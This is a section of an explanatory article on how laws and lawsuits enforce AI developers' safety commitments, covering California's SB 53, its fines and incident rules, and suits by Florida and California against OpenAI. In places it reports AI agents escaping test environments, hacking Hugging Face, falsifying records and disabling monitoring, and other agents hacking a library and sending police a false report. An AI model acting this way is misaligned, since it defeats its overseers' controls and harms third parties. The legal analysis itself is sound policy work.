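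## Laws, investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general can demand an AI developer's records and sue the company, though the state doesn't require developers to commission audits. State officials have two ways to act on a broken safety commitment. They can enforce a law such as SB 53, which makes a developer's own framework binding, or use much older laws against deceiving the public, which apply to any business that makes a false claim about safety. When Florida and California sued OpenAI in 2026, both led with the older laws.

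### What SB 53 makes binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained, or started training, the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A large group therefore can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply makes a voluntary policy legally binding. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, when it updates the document, and how it manages the risk that a model its own staff use will evade their oversight.

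However, a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The law does not specify any test a model must pass or any safeguard it must have. Larkfield, the invented developer, could write that it decides case by case whether to hire outside testers, then hire none and still be following its framework.

The law is stricter about what a company publishes with a model. By the day it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

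That definition would narrow two of the earlier disputes. If Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro today without a model card, as it did in 2025, it would have to argue that it had given the model to all its free users mainly to evaluate it. Critics of Anthropic argued over whether giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners was a "public" deployment. Under SB 53, a deployment doesn't have to be public, so the question would be whether the partners were mainly using the model or testing it.

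The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

This defence covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a company that sincerely misread its framework and so failed to follow it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's belief that the clause didn't apply could protect it from a charge of lying about compliance, but a court would still have to decide what the clause required.

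Companies may change their frameworks at any time, as long as they publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law doesn't forbid changes that weaken a framework, and it sets no standard for the justification.

### Reports that only the state sees

Large developers must now send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. In published documents, companies may redact trade secrets and material that could harm security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

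Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
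- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. That seems right for the first three definitions, since the attack caused no known deaths or injuries and no known damage on that scale. It is less clear whether the fourth applies. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to provoke deception of OpenAI, and METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their records. But the state would also have to show that the agents used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls and that this revealed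 a greater risk of catastrophe.

A later disclosure may come closer. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened in ordinary use, the exception for tests wouldn't apply. Incident reports are also confidential, so the public might never learn whether OpenAI sent the state one.

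In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI had originally opposed the law, and Constantin calls the company the first major AI developer to seek changes to it. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, because OpenAI isn't a third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal security.

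### Trusting companies and checking them

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose what they know can help lawmakers write better rules later.

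The report also finds that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models. The state must also ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

Current law does more to make companies disclose information than to let anyone verify it. Officials can receive and review documents under its reporting rules, but those rules don't provide for inspections to check, for example, whether a filter is running. Officials have to rely on general investigative powers, such as subpoenas, and a company can dispute how much it must hand over.

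The report discloses that several of its contributors have since taken jobs with organizations it discusses. One now works at Anthropic, another works at the California emergency office that receives the reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### A fine worth 26 minutes of revenue

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer can be fined for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The fine can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a watchdog group that finds a violation has to persuade that office to act.

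OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. That is about $2.3 million an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly 26 minutes of revenue. If a company of that size released a model a week early by skipping a required test, and the head start added 1% to that week's revenue, it would gain about $3.8 million. That gain would exceed the fine even if the state were certain to detect the violation and impose the maximum.

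The law would deter more if one launch could count as many separate violations, such as one for each missing safeguard or one for each day a safeguard was missing. No court appears to have decided how to count violations. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. At $1 million per violation, the state would need to prove about 385 violations to match one week of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

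Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also added the good-faith defence and narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. At $10 million, a single violation would still have cost OpenAI less than five hours of revenue, but the expected fine would have exceeded the $3.8 million gain in the example if the company thought its chance of being fined was above 38%.

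A company also faces costs that aren't listed in the statute, but only if the state opens a case. Its lawyers and engineers must answer investigators, its internal messages may become evidence, and customers may hear that a court found it had broken its own safety policy. These costs could easily exceed $1 million.

### What became of the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint gave the state an early chance to enforce the duty to comply. The attorney general's office wouldn't say at the time whether it was investigating.

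The California Attorney General's office does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint since. An October press release listed much of the office's work on AI, including its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, an inquiry into sexual images made with xAI's Grok, and letters to a dozen AI companies, but didn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have found no breach, may still be examining the complaint, or may never have opened a case. Outsiders can't tell which, so other companies can't learn from the outcome how the state interprets an ambiguous clause.

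The same complaint would be harder to make today, because OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to comply with SB 53. A critic who found a breach of the older Preparedness Framework would first have to show that the May framework contains the same requirement, or that SB 53 still binds OpenAI to the older one. The ban on false statements would help the critic somewhat, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document.

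### New York, Illinois and Europe

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but even the higher figure is small for a company with revenue in the billions. Illinois goes further than California on verification by requiring audits from 2028.

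The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

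Under California's SB 53, a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice can use its framework to show that it meets this requirement. Departing from the framework is evidence against the company, but the company could argue that it controlled the risk in another way. A company that followed a weak framework to the letter could still breach the AI Act, but not California's duty to comply.

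### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida does not need a safety framework to sue over false claims about safety. On 1 June 2026 it filed a ten-count suit against OpenAI and its CEO, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation.

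The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable although the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and gave users false information. The complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and cites the company's assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also criticizes advertisements that showed ChatGPT managing a farm or helping with healthcare but didn't warn that it could make mistakes.

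Florida could prove some of these claims false more easily than others. American courts usually treat vague praise for a company's own product as a sales pitch that no reasonable customer relies on, and a statement that safety is "core to our mission" may count as such praise. An assurance that a product is safe for teenagers is more specific, and a court can compare it with what the product did.

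Florida also sued Sam Altman personally, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman makes the release decision or chooses who does. He would personally bear a judgment against him, whereas a fine paid by OpenAI is spread across its investors. To win a judgment against him, Florida would have to connect him to the particular conduct that caused harm.

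The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, damages and the return of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). The civil case doesn't appear to have reached a judgment. A separate criminal investigation concerns the use of ChatGPT by the man accused of the April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into the product and would continue to improve it, the Associated Press reported.

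Florida's suit is relevant to safety frameworks because the state treats a developer's public assurances about safety as claims that a court can test. The suit is about a product's effect on its users, though, while the frameworks deal mostly with rarer and larger dangers.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit bears more directly on safety frameworks. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI in October, and sued on 16 November.

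The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

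That last allegation resembles a claim under SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance statute. The complaint's opening account of the case doesn't mention SB 53, and neither do the main press reports. The state could still argue that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by violating SB 53, because California courts let a plaintiff prove that a practice was "unlawful" by showing that it broke another law. The title page alone doesn't show whether the state makes that argument.

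California had practical reasons to lead with the older laws. To prove a fraudulent practice, it has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, which doesn't depend on how OpenAI worded its framework. A public nuisance claim doesn't require OpenAI to have made any statement. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

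The penalties could also be large. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count every misleading communication as a violation. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If OpenAI had misled 100,000 people, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. The state also wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

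OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and open effort to understand the problem and would keep working with the attorney general. He also cited the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

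The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI has told investigators. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted descriptions of some incidents. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. When the state served its October subpoena, Pusateri said OpenAI would provide information about the Hugging Face incident and its response.

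The state and OpenAI differ on how the company learned of the attack. The state says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August report, OpenAI said its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and then contacted Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, though on either account OpenAI discovered the attack days after it happened.

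As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations. Much will depend on what OpenAI said before July. A statement that test agents could not reach the internet would be much easier to check than one that monitoring was "robust", which might be too vague to prove false. OpenAI's August report describes how the company had meant to isolate the agents, but it came out after the attack, so it can't have misled anyone beforehand.

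California sued OpenAI even though the state benefits greatly from the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI-related investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. In the game-theoretic model by Balabanova and colleagues, a regulator that profits from AI adoption may cut back on oversight. But voters elect California's attorney general separately from the governor, so his incentives may differ from those of officials who have to balance the budget. He also acted after an attack that had made headlines for months, and his office took no visible action over the less publicized complaint in February.

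### Inquiries by other states and suits by non-profits

Other officials have questioned OpenAI without suing over the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that the state had joined 15 states in asking the company for information. OpenAI was testing an experimental model internally, although the announcement says the company "released" it in July. The distinction matters because several of a developer's duties begin only when it makes a model available to others.

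In September 2026, a non-profit public-interest law group also sued OpenAI in California over the attack. The suit alleges that the company had known its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

In November, four groups brought a broader case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that AI agents tried to hack a university library, gained access to an Australian government health database, and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. Because the suit names five companies, OpenAI can't argue that the plaintiffs singled it out.

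The groups are seeking a court order and no money. Private plaintiffs under this law can't collect the $2,500 penalties, and unlike the attorney general, they must show that the conduct cost them money or property. In 2023, the California Supreme Court decided in a case against the insurer Aetna that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to respond to the conduct. A watchdog group that spends months investigating a developer might therefore be able to sue, though the developer could argue that the group would have done the work anyway.

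### The federal government

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring deception cases anywhere in the United States. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. It isn't publicly clear which statements or practices the FTC is examining.

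The FTC's main enforcement tool is an order that controls a company's future conduct for years. The agency usually can't fine a company in a first deception case, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. For a developer with a history of loosely worded promises, an order could matter more than a fine because the FTC would help decide the order's wording.

Other parts of the federal government have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two months later, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, suggested it might use its powers to override such laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In December 2025, President Trump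 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court displaces it. A federal law that overrode only state AI rules could remove the duty to follow a framework but leave general laws against deception in place. Such a law would have little effect on California's suit. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Attorney General.

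### How each law treats the same conduct

The two kinds of law cover different failures. The table shows how they apply to Larkfield's five inconsistencies, assuming that Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to cover it and that each commitment concerns catastrophic risk.

| What Larkfield did | Under SB 53 | Under the laws on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Left a required filter off for three weeks | Breach of the duty to follow its framework | Deceptive if it told the public the filter was on |
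| Published its system card six weeks late | Breach of the duty to report by the day of release | Deceptive if customers could reasonably rely on the promised date |
| Called access for 400 engineers a pilot | Depends on what the framework means by "large-scale" | Weak case, unless the wording would mislead an ordinary reader |
| Deleted its testing requirement nine days before launch | Lawful if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | Deceptive if it went on advertising the old requirement |
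| Claimed that outsiders had tested the final model | Breach, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith | Deceptive, and the strongest case of the five |

SB 53 works best when a company has broken a precise promise, even if hardly anyone read it, while the laws on deception are most effective when a false statement reached many people. Neither does much about the deleted requirement, as long as Larkfield is open about the change.

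Both also depend on evidence that the state may have to get from the company. An employee's protected report about the filter would give the attorney general a lead to investigate. Without such a report, the state might learn about the filter only after an incident, as it did with OpenAI's test environment.

### Could enforcement weaken the promises?

The main objection to penalising broken promises is that companies will respond by promising less. This applies especially to SB 53, which lets each company write the rules that bind it. A careful company that makes 50 detailed commitments can break the law in many more ways than one that makes five vague ones.

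Suppose an AI developer, Larkfield, is deciding whether to promise outside testing of every model. The promise would earn it goodwill worth $100,000. Larkfield intends to keep the promise but sees a 10% chance of failing by mistake, and a 50% chance that the state would then fine it. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million), which is less than the goodwill is worth, so Larkfield makes the promise. If the fine is $10 million, the expected cost is $500,000, and Larkfield doesn't make it. Larger fines therefore give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also discourage them from making promises in the first place.

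The record so far doesn't show how strong this effect is. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, and Karnofsky says work on the change began much earlier. xAI replaced firm commitments with "may" in August 2025, before California had enacted the law. Companies evidently weaken their promises for other reasons too. Members of the American chemical industry's safety code improved no faster than non-members, which suggests that promises achieve little when nobody enforces them.

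One reply is for the law to set minimum content for companies' frameworks. If it required outside testing of every frontier model, Larkfield couldn't avoid the duty by leaving it out of its framework, and a larger fine would only strengthen its reason to comply. SB 53 has a weak version of this, requiring a company to address all ten subjects and publish certain facts about each model. But legislators would have to specify good tests and safeguards for a technology that changes every few months. As a partial remedy, the bill has the state's technology department review each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The legislature would still have to act on the department's advice.

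Mandatory audits are another common proposal. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Auditors would have checked whether companies followed their own protocols. Such checks make broken promises more likely to be discovered, which raises the expected cost of making a promise and breaking it. In the example, if an audit raised the chance of state action from 50% to 100%, the promise would cost Larkfield as much as it gained, even with the smaller fine. Audits help against thin promises only if the auditor also judges whether the framework is good enough, or if the law sets a minimum standard.

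A third approach is to sue on grounds that don't depend on what a company promised, as in California's nuisance claim and Florida's negligence claim. If Larkfield's agents break into a hospital's computers, having written a vague framework wouldn't help Larkfield in such a case, though a detailed one might help it show that it took reasonable care. But courts usually decide these cases years after the harm, and until they do, developers have little guidance on what the law requires of them before a release.
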